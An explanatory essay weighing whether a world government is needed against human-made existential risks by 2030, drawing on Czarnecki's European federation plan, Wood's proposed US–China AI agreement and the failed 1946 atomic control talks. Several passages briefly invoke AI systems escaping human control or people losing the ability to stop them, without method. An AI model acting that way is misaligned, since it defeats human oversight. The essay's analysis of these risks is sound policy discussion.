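# Is a world government needed against human-made existential risks, and is there time to build one?

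## The argument and its terms

A world government would be a single political authority over all of humanity, able to make binding law and enforce it against any state. None has ever existed. Proposals for one go back to antiquity, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006), and the reasons for them have changed. Dante, early in the fourteenth century, wanted a universal monarch because two quarrelling kings of equal rank have no judge above them. Albert Einstein favoured a world government before 1945, and the atomic bomb made his case urgent. Today's advocates point to climate change and advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and some set a date. Tony Czarnecki, for example, would turn a European federation into a world government by 2030.

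Opposition to world government is old too. Thomas Hobbes argued in 1651 that a world of many states is less miserable for individuals than life without any state, so people have less reason to set up a government over the states. Immanuel Kant feared in 1795 that a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then lapse into anarchy, because laws lose their force as a government's territory grows. The encyclopedia groups modern critics' objections under feasibility, desirability and necessity. A deadline makes the feasibility objection much harder to answer, since an institution that people could build in fifty years may be of no use if they need it in four.

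Malcolm Murray, who writes on AI risk, paired AI and climate change in a 2024 essay and called for strong global governance, but not a world state. Much of the dispute depends on the difference between those two demands, so the terms need some care.

### What the terms mean

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out at some point anyway, if only with the heat death of the universe, so only an early extinction is a catastrophe. The second half of the definition covers disasters that people survive, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. A war that killed a hundred million people would not qualify if the survivors could rebuild. Anyone who calls climate change existential therefore has to explain how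 its damage would become both drastic and permanent.

The remaining terms describe ways of ordering the world, and they are easiest to tell apart by what happens to a state that refuses to comply.

Global governance means the treaties, organisations and norms by which states manage shared problems without a common government. Other states may pressure or penalise a state that refuses to cooperate. Governments eradicated smallpox this way, working through the World Health Organization, which had no police to force a country to vaccinate. *Our Global Neighborhood*, the 1995 report of an international panel called the Commission on Global Governance, used the term more broadly and counted companies, citizens' movements and financial markets among those who govern. The panel added that none of this implied "world government or world federalism".

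A supranational authority can bind a state that votes no, but only in a limited field. On 26 January 2026, according to the Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026), ministers of the European Union (EU) adopted a regulation to phase out Russian gas. S&P Global reported 24 member states in favour, Hungary and Slovakia against, and Bulgaria abstaining. According to gCaptain, the drafters designed the ban to pass by a reinforced majority so that the two opponents could not block it. Both announced that they would go to court, but The Insider noted that the regulation still binds them. Member states must renew EU sanctions unanimously every six months, however, so a single refusal is enough to end them. Even where the other states can outvote a member, the EU has only the powers that its treaties grant, and a member may leave, as the United Kingdom did in 2020.

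A state under a world government could neither veto its laws nor leave. Theorists differ widely on what else a world government would require. The international lawyer Richard Falk set a demanding minimum, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes: compulsory settlement of all disputes by a third party, complete disarmament of states, a global legislature with means of enforcement, and some centralised leadership. No world government has existed, but Einstein's 1946 plan would have given one "the sole disposition of offensive weapons". Alexander Wendt, who thinks a world state is inevitable, asks for less. He holds that it could let states keep their armies and do without a single leader, provided that it had a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence.

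Singleton is the broadest of the terms. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A world republic could be a singleton, and so could a dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful superintelligent machine, meaning an AI system far beyond the best humans in nearly every field. In another of Bostrom's examples, people who keep a certain moral code give preferential treatment to others who keep it. Once enough people have joined, those outside are at a disadvantage, and the code may spread until everyone follows it. If it is detailed enough to coordinate the whole of society, it forms a singleton without a ruler, a parliament or a police force. A government of the entire Earth would not be a singleton if independent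 space colonies lay within reach. Bostrom holds that all singletons can solve global coordination problems. So even if only a singleton could solve a problem, that singleton might not have to be a world government.

### The argument in five steps

With the terms fixed, the case for a world government by 2030 runs as follows.

1. The danger is global: it threatens every country, wherever it begins.
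2. States acting separately will not contain it.
3. Only an authority above the states can contain it.
4. The danger becomes irreversible by about 2030.
5. Therefore the authority must exist by then.

The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö has defended the first three steps for years, but without the date. He wrote in *Global democracy* that problems of war, justice and the environment "cannot be solved within nation states". The publisher's description of his 2023 book *From Despotism to Democracy*, on Ciando's page, presents a world government as the way out of the tragedy of the commons, in which users ruin a shared resource because each gains by taking more. According to the same description on Bokus, the stakes "have become existential".

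Many opponents of a world state accept the first two steps of the argument but reject the third. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes liberal theorists such as John Rawls and Thomas Pogge as rejecting a world state while calling for international institutions that would restrict sovereignty much more than it is restricted now. States could act together under a treaty instead of acting separately or submitting to an authority above them, and the second premise does not rule this out. A defender of the argument therefore has to show that treaties fail too.

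The third step also supports something less than a world government. The EU has authority over its members on gas imports, and a global body could have similar powers over only AI training or carbon emissions. The political scientist Thomas Weiss, whom the encyclopedia also quotes, finds today's voluntary bodies "so obviously inadequate" that he doubts effective governance is possible without "some supranational characteristics at the global level". That is far less than what Falk lists. So someone could accept all five steps and conclude only that the world needs one or two strong agencies by 2030.

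"Needed" could mean that a world government is necessary, sufficient or merely helpful. If it is necessary, the danger cannot be contained without one, and a single clear case of a treaty containing a danger refutes the claim for dangers of that kind. If it is sufficient, having one guarantees containment. This is hard to believe, because governments regularly fail to prevent disasters on their own territory. The Soviet state, for example, had full authority over the reactor at Chernobyl and still did not prevent the accident. The weakest reading is that a world government would be helpful, lowering the risk from, say, 20% to 15%. That gain must be weighed against the dangers of a world government, and a 10% chance of permanent tyranny would outweigh it.

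The five-step argument requires the first of these readings, necessity. Much of the case for world government supports only the last. In *The controversial case for a world government*, for example, Koenig-Archibugi argues that it may be more plausible and desirable than its critics suppose, which is a claim about merit, not survival. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* directly disputes necessity, arguing that the world's problems do not require a world government. It adds that people harmed by such a government's policies would have no other country to move to.

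### Two kinds of coordination problem

Whether treaties are enough depends on the kind of problem they address. Suppose there are ten equal countries, each of which can cut its emissions at a cost of 4. Each country's cut brings a benefit of 1 to all ten, including itself. A country that cuts alone pays 4 and gets back 1, a loss of 3. If all ten cut, each pays 4 and receives 10, a gain of 6. But if one country then stopped while the others continued, it would save 4 and lose only 1, raising its gain to 9. This is free riding, enjoying the benefit of others' restraint without bearing the cost. Whatever the other nine do, a country is better off by 3 if it does not cut.

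A world government could solve this by fining each country that fails to cut. Any fine above 3 makes cutting the better choice. An equal penalty imposed by the other countries, such as a tariff, would have the same effect, provided they actually impose it.

Smaller groups can also gain by cooperating. If five countries cut together, each gives up 4 and receives 5, a gain of 1. Suppose they agree to cut only as long as all five do. A member that leaves then ends the agreement and gets 0 instead of 1, so none has a reason to leave. The five outsiders receive 5 each without cutting, and they have no reason to join, since a sixth member would gain only 2. The ten countries gain 30 in total, against 60 under full cooperation. In this simple model, a treaty that no authority enforces achieves half of the possible gain.

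Climate change resembles this free-rider problem, and Tännsjö explains the slow response to it in much the same way. But the comparison is imperfect, because real countries are unequal and the cost of a cut can change. A country large enough to gain 5 from its own cut would pay the cost of 4 without waiting for others. If clean energy became so cheap that a cut cost less than 1, every country would make the cut out of self-interest, and no enforcement would be needed.

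The other kind of problem arises when any one actor can cause the disaster for everybody. Suppose ten actors each have an independent 1% chance of causing it in any year. Each then has a 99% chance of getting through a year safely, so the chance that all ten do so for ten years is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance of disaster within the decade is therefore about 63%, even though each actor's annual risk is small.

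Partial agreement works poorly here. If nine of the ten actors stop completely, the risk over the decade falls sharply, to about 10%. But the last actor still adds its 1% a year, and after a century the total is back at 63%. The nine have to use the extra time to bring in the tenth. Outvoting it is not enough, because somebody also has to find out what it is doing. That makes verification, the means by which parties check on one another, as important as legal power. Bostrom later built his "vulnerable world" thought experiment around technologies of this sort.

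Advanced AI looks like this second problem if a single developer's system could escape human control and do worldwide harm. Again the model fits only in part. The 1% is an assumption, and no measured figure exists. It is also doubtful that the risks are independent, since developers use similar methods and may make the same mistakes. If all ten actors failed together or not at all, the risk over the decade would be about 10% instead of 63%. On the other hand, developers race one another, which can raise each one's yearly risk. A developer that slows down bears the loss of its lead alone, while everyone shares the added safety, so the free-rider problem returns. Bostrom lists dangerous arms races among the coordination problems that may be unsolvable in a world without a singleton. The number of actors matters too. If only a few companies in a few countries can build the most dangerous systems,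 an agreement among those countries' governments might cover them all, whereas a technology within the reach of thousands would require something much closer to worldwide policing.

### The timing test

The fourth and fifth steps of the argument test whether the institution can be built in less time than remains before the deadline. From October 2026 to the end of 2030 is a little over four years. An institution that takes three years to build would be ready with about a year to spare, while one that takes ten would be nearly six years late. Building time should be counted until the institution can enforce something, which may be long after its charter is signed. The best evidence for building time is how long past political unions took to form.

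Nobody knows exactly when the point of no return will come or when a new institution could be ready, and a estimate based on a single date leaves out that uncertainty. Suppose that the point of no return is equally likely to come in 2030, in 2040, in 2060 or never, and that the institution is equally likely to be ready in 2035 or in 2050. If 2030 were the only possible date, the institution would certainly be too late. Across the whole range, an institution ready in 2035 is in time in three cases out of four, and one ready in 2050 in two out of four, for an average of 62.5%. That figure includes the 25% chance that the point of no return never comes, so the chance that the institution arrives in time to prevent a real danger is 37.5%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a project that looks hopeless against one date can still be worth starting, and why missing 2030 would not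 by itself be a reason to stop.

The calculation treats the building time and the deadline as unrelated, but they may not be. Bostrom observes that a catastrophe could speed up the creation of a singleton, and that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars. A frightening near miss might shorten the building time just when the deadline is close, though a danger that gave no warning would not. Haste is also risky, because with a singleton "all the eggs are in one basket", as Bostrom puts it, and a badly designed world authority could be very hard to undo.

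Climate change and AI also need separate estimates. A climate tipping point, past which part of the climate system keeps changing by itself, and a loss of control over AI have different causes, and there is no reason to expect both in the same year. The effects of delay also differ. Climate damage grows with every further fraction of a degree, so an authority established in 2040 could still prevent much of it. If humans had already lost the ability to correct or stop their AI systems, a new authority might be unable to govern anything.

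## A European Federation as world government by 2030

On 2 December 2019 the economist Tony Czarnecki gave a lecture for the Federal Trust, a British think tank that studies federal government. He proposed that the European Union should become a federation and then grow until it included all of humanity. His book on the subject, *Democracy for Human Federation*, was about to come out. Czarnecki had founded Sustensis, a London think tank concerned with how people could live alongside superintelligence. He also belonged to London Futurists, whose chair, David Wood, responded to the lecture.

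Czarnecki's plan includes all five steps of the argument for a world government by 2030. In answer to the objection that nobody could build one so quickly, Czarnecki proposes that the world convert an institution it already has.

### The steps of the plan

The Federal Trust's *Preparing Humanity for coexistence with Superintelligence* (2019), the notice for the lecture, sets out Czarnecki's reasoning. He argues that democracy has long had faults, but its present crisis coincides with a growing danger from man-made existential risks, including global warming, biotechnology and nuclear war. He considers AI one of the biggest risks of the next two decades, since a superintelligence could wipe out humanity out of malice or because of a mistake by its designers. Democracy therefore needs deep reform by about 2030, "while we may still retain control over the maturing Superintelligence". In his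 view, there is no time to create a new global organisation with enough economic, technological and military power to act as a de facto world government, so an existing organisation must take on that role and gradually become what he calls a Human Federation.

He wants the reform to unite people so that they get through the next several decades safely, and to lead to a superintelligence that is friendly because it shares humanity's "Universal Values" and democratic principles. Protecting people from dangerous AI requires authority over whoever might build it. The federation would also need laboratories, computers and engineers good enough to create a friendly superintelligence before somebody else builds a hostile one. A government could have either the authority or the technical capacity without the other. A better parliament could settle which values the machine ought to have, but engineers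 would still need a reliable method of giving it those values.

Czarnecki's date of 2030 applies to the reform of democracy. He set no date for completing the Human Federation, which he expected to form gradually. For him, "world government by 2030" therefore means a European federation powerful enough to act as a world government while most of the world is still outside it.

### Where the date comes from

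Czarnecki's two time spans do not quite match. Two decades from the lecture end in 2039, yet he wanted the reform finished by about 2030. Both could hold if people lost control of AI well before it reached its full power, because the last chance to act would then come years before the disaster. That position is coherent, but it needs evidence about when people would lose control, and the notice gives none. It contains no forecast, measurement of AI progress or account of what would happen in 2030. Czarnecki was also cautious about the year, writing of "about 2030" and of control that people "may" still have by then.

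The notice also treats superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the same thing. Most writers distinguish them, using AGI for AI that matches humans across most intellectual work. Czarnecki's superintelligence would be "thousands of times more intelligent than all humans", which is a much higher bar, so someone who predicts AGI by 2030 is not necessarily predicting superintelligence in his sense.

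Czarnecki gave no date for climate change. He lists global warming in the notice only as one of the man-made risks, without a temperature limit or a tipping point. His 2030 deadline therefore depends entirely on AI. If it turned out that control over AI was safe until 2045, his argument would give no climate-related reason to form a European federation by 2030.

He has kept the 2030 date. In an interview about his book *Becoming a Butterfly* on the podcast Artificial Intelligence and You, he discussed European and global economic structures for sustaining technological evolution. When he returned to the podcast with a new paper, *How Might Transhumans Control Superintelligence?*, he still expected a "tipping point" in 2030. (A transhuman is a person whose abilities technology has raised beyond the ordinary human range.) Nearly seven of the eleven years between the lecture and the end of 2030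 have passed, leaving just over four for the same amount of work.

### Why the European Union

Czarnecki selected the EU from ten candidates. The notice does not list the other nine or give any scoring, but he made clear that the chosen organisation would need enough economic, technological and military power to act for the world. Maturity is a further criterion in a description of Sustensis on the website of the Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit concerned with existential risks. The proposal there is "evolving the most mature organisation, such as the European Union, into a Human Federation".

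Comparing the EU with the United Nations and NATO, which may or may not have been on his list, helps to explain the choice. The UN includes almost every state, but it has no army or tax revenue of its own, and any of the five permanent members of its Security Council, including the United States and China, can veto a decision to use force. NATO has far more military power than the EU because it includes the United States, but it does not make laws. The EU has a directly elected parliament, a court and a common currency, and it can bind a member that votes no, as it did with Hungary and Slovakia over Russian gas. It is the closest existing thing to a government above states. But it is a weak candidate in military terms, because its members keep their own armies and each can veto a common foreign policy.

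To make the EU a federation, its members would have to give up much of that control. The Union of European Federalists (2026), which campaigns for a European federation, wants it to have a federal government, a parliament, a senate representing the member states, and a court of justice. The federation would have exclusive powers over foreign affairs and defence, and national ministers would lose their veto in the Council. When the group presented these goals in March 2026, it was still waiting for treaty reform and a federal constitution. The aim is much older than Czarnecki's plan. Federalists have regarded the European Coal and Steel Community as "the first step towards the European Federation" since the French government proposed it in 1950, according to the Union of European Federalists (2025).

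This weakens the claim that conversion is quick. Conversion saves the work of setting up courts, offices and a budget, but these are the parts of a union that the Europeans have already managed to build. They would still have to give up powers they have declined to hand over for three quarters of a century, above all their vetoes and control of their armies. An existing organisation gives them no obvious new reason to do so, though a sudden fright about AI might. Czarnecki himself acknowledged that the political trend in the EU was against him, and the United Kingdom left the Union sixty days after his lecture.

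It would also be difficult for a European federation to grow into a world one. Under the EU's present treaty, only European states may apply to join, and the member states rejected Morocco in 1987 because it was not European. Every member would have to ratify a change to this rule. Applicants must also respect democracy and the rule of law, which China, a one-party state, could not do without a change of regime. The federation could drop this requirement, but then it would no longer spread the democratic principles that Czarnecki wants a superintelligence to inherit. It could instead leave the EU as it is and join with other powers under a new treaty, but that would be very close to creating a new global organisation, and Czarnecki's proposal starts from the premise that there is no time to create one.

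### Wood's alternative

Wood shares Czarnecki's sense of urgency. In a July 2024 post on his blog, he compared large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to the earthquake that damaged Pompeii seventeen years before Vesuvius buried it. He thought it would probably be too late to change course once AI systems could improve themselves with little human help. But *A bump on the road* (Wood, 2024), written that November, proposes an agreement among governments as the remedy. It discusses Donald Trump's return to the White House and does not respond to Czarnecki, but its plan differs from his at nearly every step.

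Wood's agreement has to begin with the United States and China, then extend rapidly to the EU, Japan, Russia, India, the United Kingdom and several others. He expects many countries to say that they are ready to join, but he sees "little utility" in such offers unless they come from the countries that control the resources for building dangerous systems. By that standard, a European federation's offer would have little utility despite the federation's size, because it would not control those resources.

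The leaders would keep their sovereignty, provided that they maintained a common safety framework. Governments would limit the spread and use of very large computing resources, and inspectors would monitor and audit compliance. Wood thinks this is possible because preventing a catastrophe is in every leader's own interest, and because AI without general intelligence can supply the economic and humanitarian benefits they hope for. If he is right about the benefits, countries give up little by complying and have little reason to free ride. But if general systems turn out to be much more useful, in war or in business, each government has a strong reason to cheat, and the agreement depends on inspectors detecting violations.

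Wood's scheme would limit sovereignty more than he suggests. States would place their AI systems under the framework's "remote supervision", and groups and individuals who had not signed up would face measures against them. A body with such powers might well have to be supranational, but it would still be far from a world government, since it would have no say over taxes, borders or armies. Wood also concedes that nobody has yet properly developed the framework and that somebody must be persuaded to sign first. His scheme depends on getting two rivals to trust each other rather than on building a federation, which involves far fewer parties but may be no easier.

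Wood and Czarnecki also seem to want different things from AI. Wood wants to prevent people from building a catastrophically dangerous superintelligence, while Czarnecki, in 2019, wanted to create a superintelligence with the right values. Czarnecki's emphasis may have shifted since then. In September 2024, Wood mentioned Czarnecki's article "Taking Control over AI before it starts controlling us" on the Sustensis website, but the title alone is weak evidence of a change of mind, and it is compatible with the federation plan.

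### A federation without the United States and China

Czarnecki argues that AI could wipe out humanity and that only an authority above the states can prevent this. If so, that authority must reach every place where people could build such a system, and most of those places are outside the EU. *AI preparedness*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, puts Europe's share of the world's AI computing capacity at only 5%. The think tank's *The closing window for AI governance* points out that companies outside Europe develop most of the leading systems.

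A federation could do little to reduce the risk by governing only itself. In the earlier model, ten actors create a 63% risk of disaster over a decade. If the federation completely stopped one of them, the risk would fall to about 60%, and if it grew to include five, the risk would still be about 40%. These figures are illustrative, but they show a mismatch in Czarnecki's plan. His deadline comes from AI, but gradual growth is much better suited to climate change, where each new member prevents some damage.

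Even if he means the European federation only as a first step, with the great powers to follow, the plan would be decisive only if they refused common limits on AI at first and Europe had the means to change their minds. The federation could not compel the United States and China, two nuclear powers, to obey it, and if they were already willing to accept limits, they could agree on them directly, as Wood proposes, without waiting for Europe to federate.

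Europe does have some leverage outside its borders. Companies that want to sell to its roughly 450 million people must follow its rules, and many find it simpler to follow them everywhere. The Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced computer chips, so a federation in charge of its own foreign trade could threaten to withhold them. But a company or army that uses an AI system only internally doesn't need European customers. Chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States already own many of ASML's machines, which also contain American parts, so the US government could retaliate. The EU can also use both kinds of leverage to some extent without becoming a federation. It has adopted a broad law on AI, the AI Act, though the Centre for Future Generations points out that it doesn't cover defence or the concentration of power.

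Czarnecki also wanted the federation to develop a friendly superintelligence. If it did so before anyone else, it might not need legal authority over the United States or China, because the superintelligence could perhaps protect people from hostile ones. But Europe would enter that race with a twentieth of the world's AI computing capacity.

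## The atomic bomb and the first deadline, 1945 to 1949

Czarnecki's argument about AI follows one that physicists made about the atomic bomb. In the summer of 1945 only the United States could build the weapon, and some of the scientists who had worked on it warned that other countries would catch up within a few years. They wanted international control in place before an arms race began. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and three weeks after the attack on Hiroshima, and there was still no international control. Advocates of a world government by 2030 also have about four years left.

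### Why the secret would not last

Eight weeks before Hiroshima, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) warned the US government in *The Franck Report* that secrecy could protect the country for only a few years, because scientists abroad already knew the basic physics. The seven scientists worked in Chicago for the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the bomb. They argued that the United States could not monopolise the world's uranium either, since the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the Earth's land and almost certainly had deposits of its own. They also thought a larger stockpile would not make the country safe, because an enemy who feared being outgunned would be tempted to strike first, perhaps with bombs hidden in American cities.

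Since the scientists saw no military defence against such an attack, they concluded that protection could "only come from the political organization of the world". Ideally, an international authority would make it impossible for states to use force against each other. But they accepted a narrower agreement against a nuclear arms race as second best, if it had real controls. An international board could ration uranium ore so that no country had enough for bombs, or it could track every pound mined. The only other protection they could think of was to scatter American industry and the people of the big cities across the country.

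Albert Einstein wanted much more than uranium controls. In an interview published in the *Atlantic Monthly* in November 1945, he proposed that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union found a world government and give it all their military strength. The Soviet Union would write the first draft of the constitution, which he hoped would ease its distrust. He feared the tyranny of a world government, but he feared another war more. The danger he described was not existential, however, because he did not expect an atomic war to end civilisation. He thought that perhaps two-thirds of humanity would die, but that the survivors would have enough books and capable people to start again.

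The hydrogen bomb, which is far more powerful, changed his assessment. The manifesto that Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell issued with other scientists in 1955 warned that a war with such bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race" (quoted in Beard and Bronson, *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, 2023). So the first campaign for a world government to prevent a man-made catastrophe began before its supporters had good reason to think that the catastrophe could cause human extinction.

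In March 1946 Einstein, Robert Oppenheimer, Leo Szilard and other scientists made the case to the public in the short book *One World or None*. Its contributors did not all want the same institution, but they agreed that the American monopoly on the bomb was temporary. Russell agreed and argued that only an international government with a monopoly of the major weapons could prevent an atomic war. He thought the United States had to use its brief advantage to create such a government.

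### How much time was left

Franck and his colleagues estimated that other countries would need three or four years after the first demonstration of the bomb to overcome the American head start. That pointed to 1948 or 1949. According to the history *The Manhattan Project*, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime science, had also expected the lead to last no more than three or four years. Most later estimates were longer. The historian Michael Gordin collected several of them and explains in *How Long Until Armageddon?* why they differed so much.

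| Forecaster | When | Time to a Soviet bomb | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | six years | 1951 |
| General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years | 1960 to 1965 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists, in *One World or None* | 1946 | five years | about 1951 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | May 1948 | at least four years | 1952 or later |
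| Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | September 1948 | probably about five years | mid-1953 |

Groves knew more about the Manhattan Project than anyone else, and he gave the longest estimate. He told the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) that other countries could learn the basic science in about two years, but that a country working in complete secrecy would probably need 15 to 20 years to produce a bomb. He based this on the industrial effort. More than 10,000 subcontractors had supplied the Hanford plutonium works, and he thought at least half of them had needed special know-how. When the chairman asked whether the figure was a pure guess, Groves said it was his guess and that the true answer might be 40 or 50 years. He had not changed his mind by June 1948, when he wrote in a magazine article, quoted in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, that the Soviet Union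 would have needed a decade even with the complete American blueprints.

Groves also had a reason for confidence that he could not share. Gordin explains that the Americans and their partners had secretly gained control of 97% of the world's known uranium. The uranium shortage and the damage to Soviet industry did hamper the Soviet project. But Groves did not allow for Joseph Stalin's ability to force an impoverished country to put the bomb first, and he seems to have ignored what Soviet spies had learned inside the Manhattan Project. The physicists' estimates came closer, but partly by accident, since many of them had paid too little attention to the industrial obstacles.

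Gordin also notes that many forecasters gave the same number but meant different things by it. "Five years" could mean five years to a working reactor, a first test or a useful stockpile, and people who said it in 1945 were still saying it in 1947 and 1949. In 1948 the CIA estimated that the first Soviet test would probably come almost eight years after Hiroshima. It came in about half that time, a comparison the historian Houghton also makes.

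The sooner American officials expected to lose their monopoly on the bomb, the more valuable an international agreement looked. If the monopoly would last only until 1949, the United States would be giving up something it was about to lose anyway. Officials who accepted Groves's forecast could expect to keep it until the 1960s, so they had much less reason to make concessions.

### Owning the dangerous work

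The first detailed American plan came from five consultants to the State Department, including Oppenheimer. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) rejected the obvious solution, a ban on atomic weapons with inspectors to enforce it. The report is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, after Dean Acheson, who headed the supervising committee, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants.

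Inspection would be difficult because a country making fuel for power stations would do much of the same work as a country making bombs. If states could run their own uranium plants, inspectors would have to judge what the operators intended to do with the product. They would need to know as much about the technology as the operators, who might be hiding new discoveries from them. The consultants cited an estimate that a single plant for separating uranium would need 300 inspectors, who would have to question people of every rank. The consultants also expected mutual suspicion to lead countries to start secret programmes.

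The consultants proposed taking the dangerous work away from states. An international Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium and run the plants that produced material for bombs. States and companies could still do safer work, such as research with small reactors. This would make inspection far simpler, because any bomb-material plant run by anyone else would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to prove what its owners intended. The approach depended on the fact that nobody could make atomic explosives on a large scale without uranium. If clay or iron had served as well, the consultants wrote, protection would have been vastly more difficult.

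The Authority would have had no army able to defend its plants against the countries around them. Barnard and colleagues therefore wanted to spread the plants and stockpiles among many countries. If one government seized the plants on its soil, the others would know at once that it was preparing for war, and they could take over the plants on their own territory. Atomic weapons might return, but nobody could use them in a surprise attack. In effect, the plan relied on states being able to rearm, whereas a world government with a monopoly of force could itself have stopped the offender.

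The consultants expected the system to take years to set up. The Authority would start by surveying and controlling raw materials, then move to production plants and finally to research on explosives. The United States would also release its knowledge in stages. Acheson's committee thought the first disclosures might shorten a capable country's five-year bomb programme by as much as a year. The United States would eventually have to stop making bombs, but neither the consultants nor the committee said when.

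### Baruch's offer and Gromyko's reply

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, a body of twelve countries set up to work out controls. In his speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch (1946) kept the Authority and its control of dangerous plants, but added penalties that states would agree on in advance. These would cover offences such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants or obstructing its work. No country could use its veto in the UN Security Council to protect a violator. Baruch wanted punishment to be quick because a government that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

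Baruch did not explain how anyone would punish a great power. Without a veto, the other states could have lawfully condemned the Soviet Union for a violation, but they might still have had to go to war to stop it. His Authority would have been supranational but not a world government, because states would have kept their armies and all their powers outside atomic energy.

The order of the steps caused as much trouble as the veto. Baruch promised that the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and share all its know-how, but only after the system of control was working and the penalties were in force. Until then, other countries would have to open their territory to the Authority and put their uranium under its control while the United States remained the only nuclear power.

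Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, and reversed the order. Under his terms, described in a contemporary newspaper report, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, states would outlaw the production and use of atomic weapons, destroy existing stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six. Only the United States had any stocks to destroy. In July, according to another press report, *Soviet's Proposal*, Gromyko argued that each country should punish violators within its own borders. In response, the Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, listed earlier weapons bans that had failed, including the ban on dum-dum bullets. The report *Atomic Energy* records that on 31 July Gromyko said the Security Council could also impose sanctions, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. He also said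 the importance of inspection was greatly exaggerated.

Each government was asking the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union could have given up its own programme and then found that the Americans always had another reason to keep their bombs. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans could have destroyed their bombs while Soviet scientists went on working at a site closed to inspectors.

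On 30 December 1946 the commission adopted a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. According to a dispatch in the Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, the 85-page report placed the ban on atomic weapons inside a general treaty on control. That morning Gromyko had again demanded that the ban come first. The commission could only make recommendations to the Security Council, so the vote settled little. The UN General Assembly approved the control plan in 1948, but the Soviet Union kept returning to its 1946 proposals, as a delegate complained in a later debate recorded by the Assembly.

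Historians have good evidence that Moscow would have refused a softer offer too. The US Department of Energy's technical information office, OSTI, describes the exchange as "a debate in name only", with neither side inclined to move. It cites the American embassy in Moscow, which judged that the Soviets had no intention of abandoning their "own gigantic atomic research project". The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or even desirable. The American refusal to compromise on the veto made agreement harder, but Stalin would still have wanted a bomb if the Americans had given way.

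Even an agreement in December 1946, eleven months after the General Assembly created the commission, might have come too late. The Soviet test was 32 months away. Before then, negotiators would have had to write a charter, national legislatures would have had to ratify it, and the Authority would have had to survey the world's uranium and take over mines and plants in many countries.

### The federalists and Russell's threat

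Many supporters of world government thought that controls on uranium were not enough while states could still go to war. In February 1947 several American groups merged to form the United World Federalists, which wanted to turn the UN into a federation that could make and enforce law. By 1949 it had about 47,000 members, or roughly one American in 3,000. World federation had wider political support. About twenty state legislatures had passed resolutions in favour of it, and in June 1949 more than ninety members of the US House of Representatives sponsored one.

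Those resolutions committed nobody to a particular constitution or to a date for giving up the army. The support did not last. After the Korean War began in June 1950, membership fell and many of the states withdrew their resolutions. Anti-communist politicians treated world government as disloyal, and few Americans wanted to share a government with the Soviet Union. The movement also needed Stalin's consent as much as that of Congress, and it had little chance of winning him over.

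In a 1946 article, Russell argued that the United States and its allies should press the Soviet Union to join an international government, even at the risk of war. He expected Stalin to give way. If Stalin refused, Russell thought war would come sooner or later anyway, and would be less destructive before the Soviet Union had atomic bombs. He later denied having supported such a threat, but acknowledged it in a 1959 BBC interview and said he did not regret it. By then he was campaigning for nuclear disarmament, but he saw no contradiction, because he thought the threat had made sense only while one side had the bomb.

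Russell's reasoning is hard to avoid for anyone certain that catastrophe will follow once the deadline passes, because almost any smaller disaster beforehand then seems worth risking. But Russell could not know that war was inevitable, and the threat might well have failed. In mid-1947 the Americans had only about thirteen atomic bombs, while the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe. Even if the threat had worked, a government that joined under duress would have had strong reasons to cheat on the controls, and the world authority would have begun with a hostile great power as a member.

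### Wrong, or lucky?

After the Soviet test, the editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* moved its Doomsday Clock, a symbol of how close people are to destroying the world, from seven minutes to midnight to three minutes to midnight. The chemist Harold Urey told *Time*, "We were never so sorry in our lives that we were so right." The scientists had been right that the American monopoly would be short and that an arms race would follow, which soon produced the hydrogen bomb. Yet 77 years after the deadline passed, there has been neither a nuclear war nor a world government.

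One reading is that a world government was not needed. Governments managed the nuclear danger in other ways, including deterrence, in which each side refrains from attacking because the other could strike back, and agreements such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The weapons also spread more slowly than many people feared. Beard and Bronson recall that President Kennedy thought there might be 25 nuclear-armed states by the end of the 1970s, but only ten have ever built the weapons, and South Africa has since given them up. Many other states could have built them but chose not to.

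The other reading is that these arrangements did not contain the danger and people were lucky. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. According to Beard and Bronson, its commander took this for an attack and wanted to use nuclear weapons, but another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, overruled him. Arkhipov was chief of staff of a group of four submarines and happened to be aboard that one. Accounts from the crew differ on how close they came to firing.

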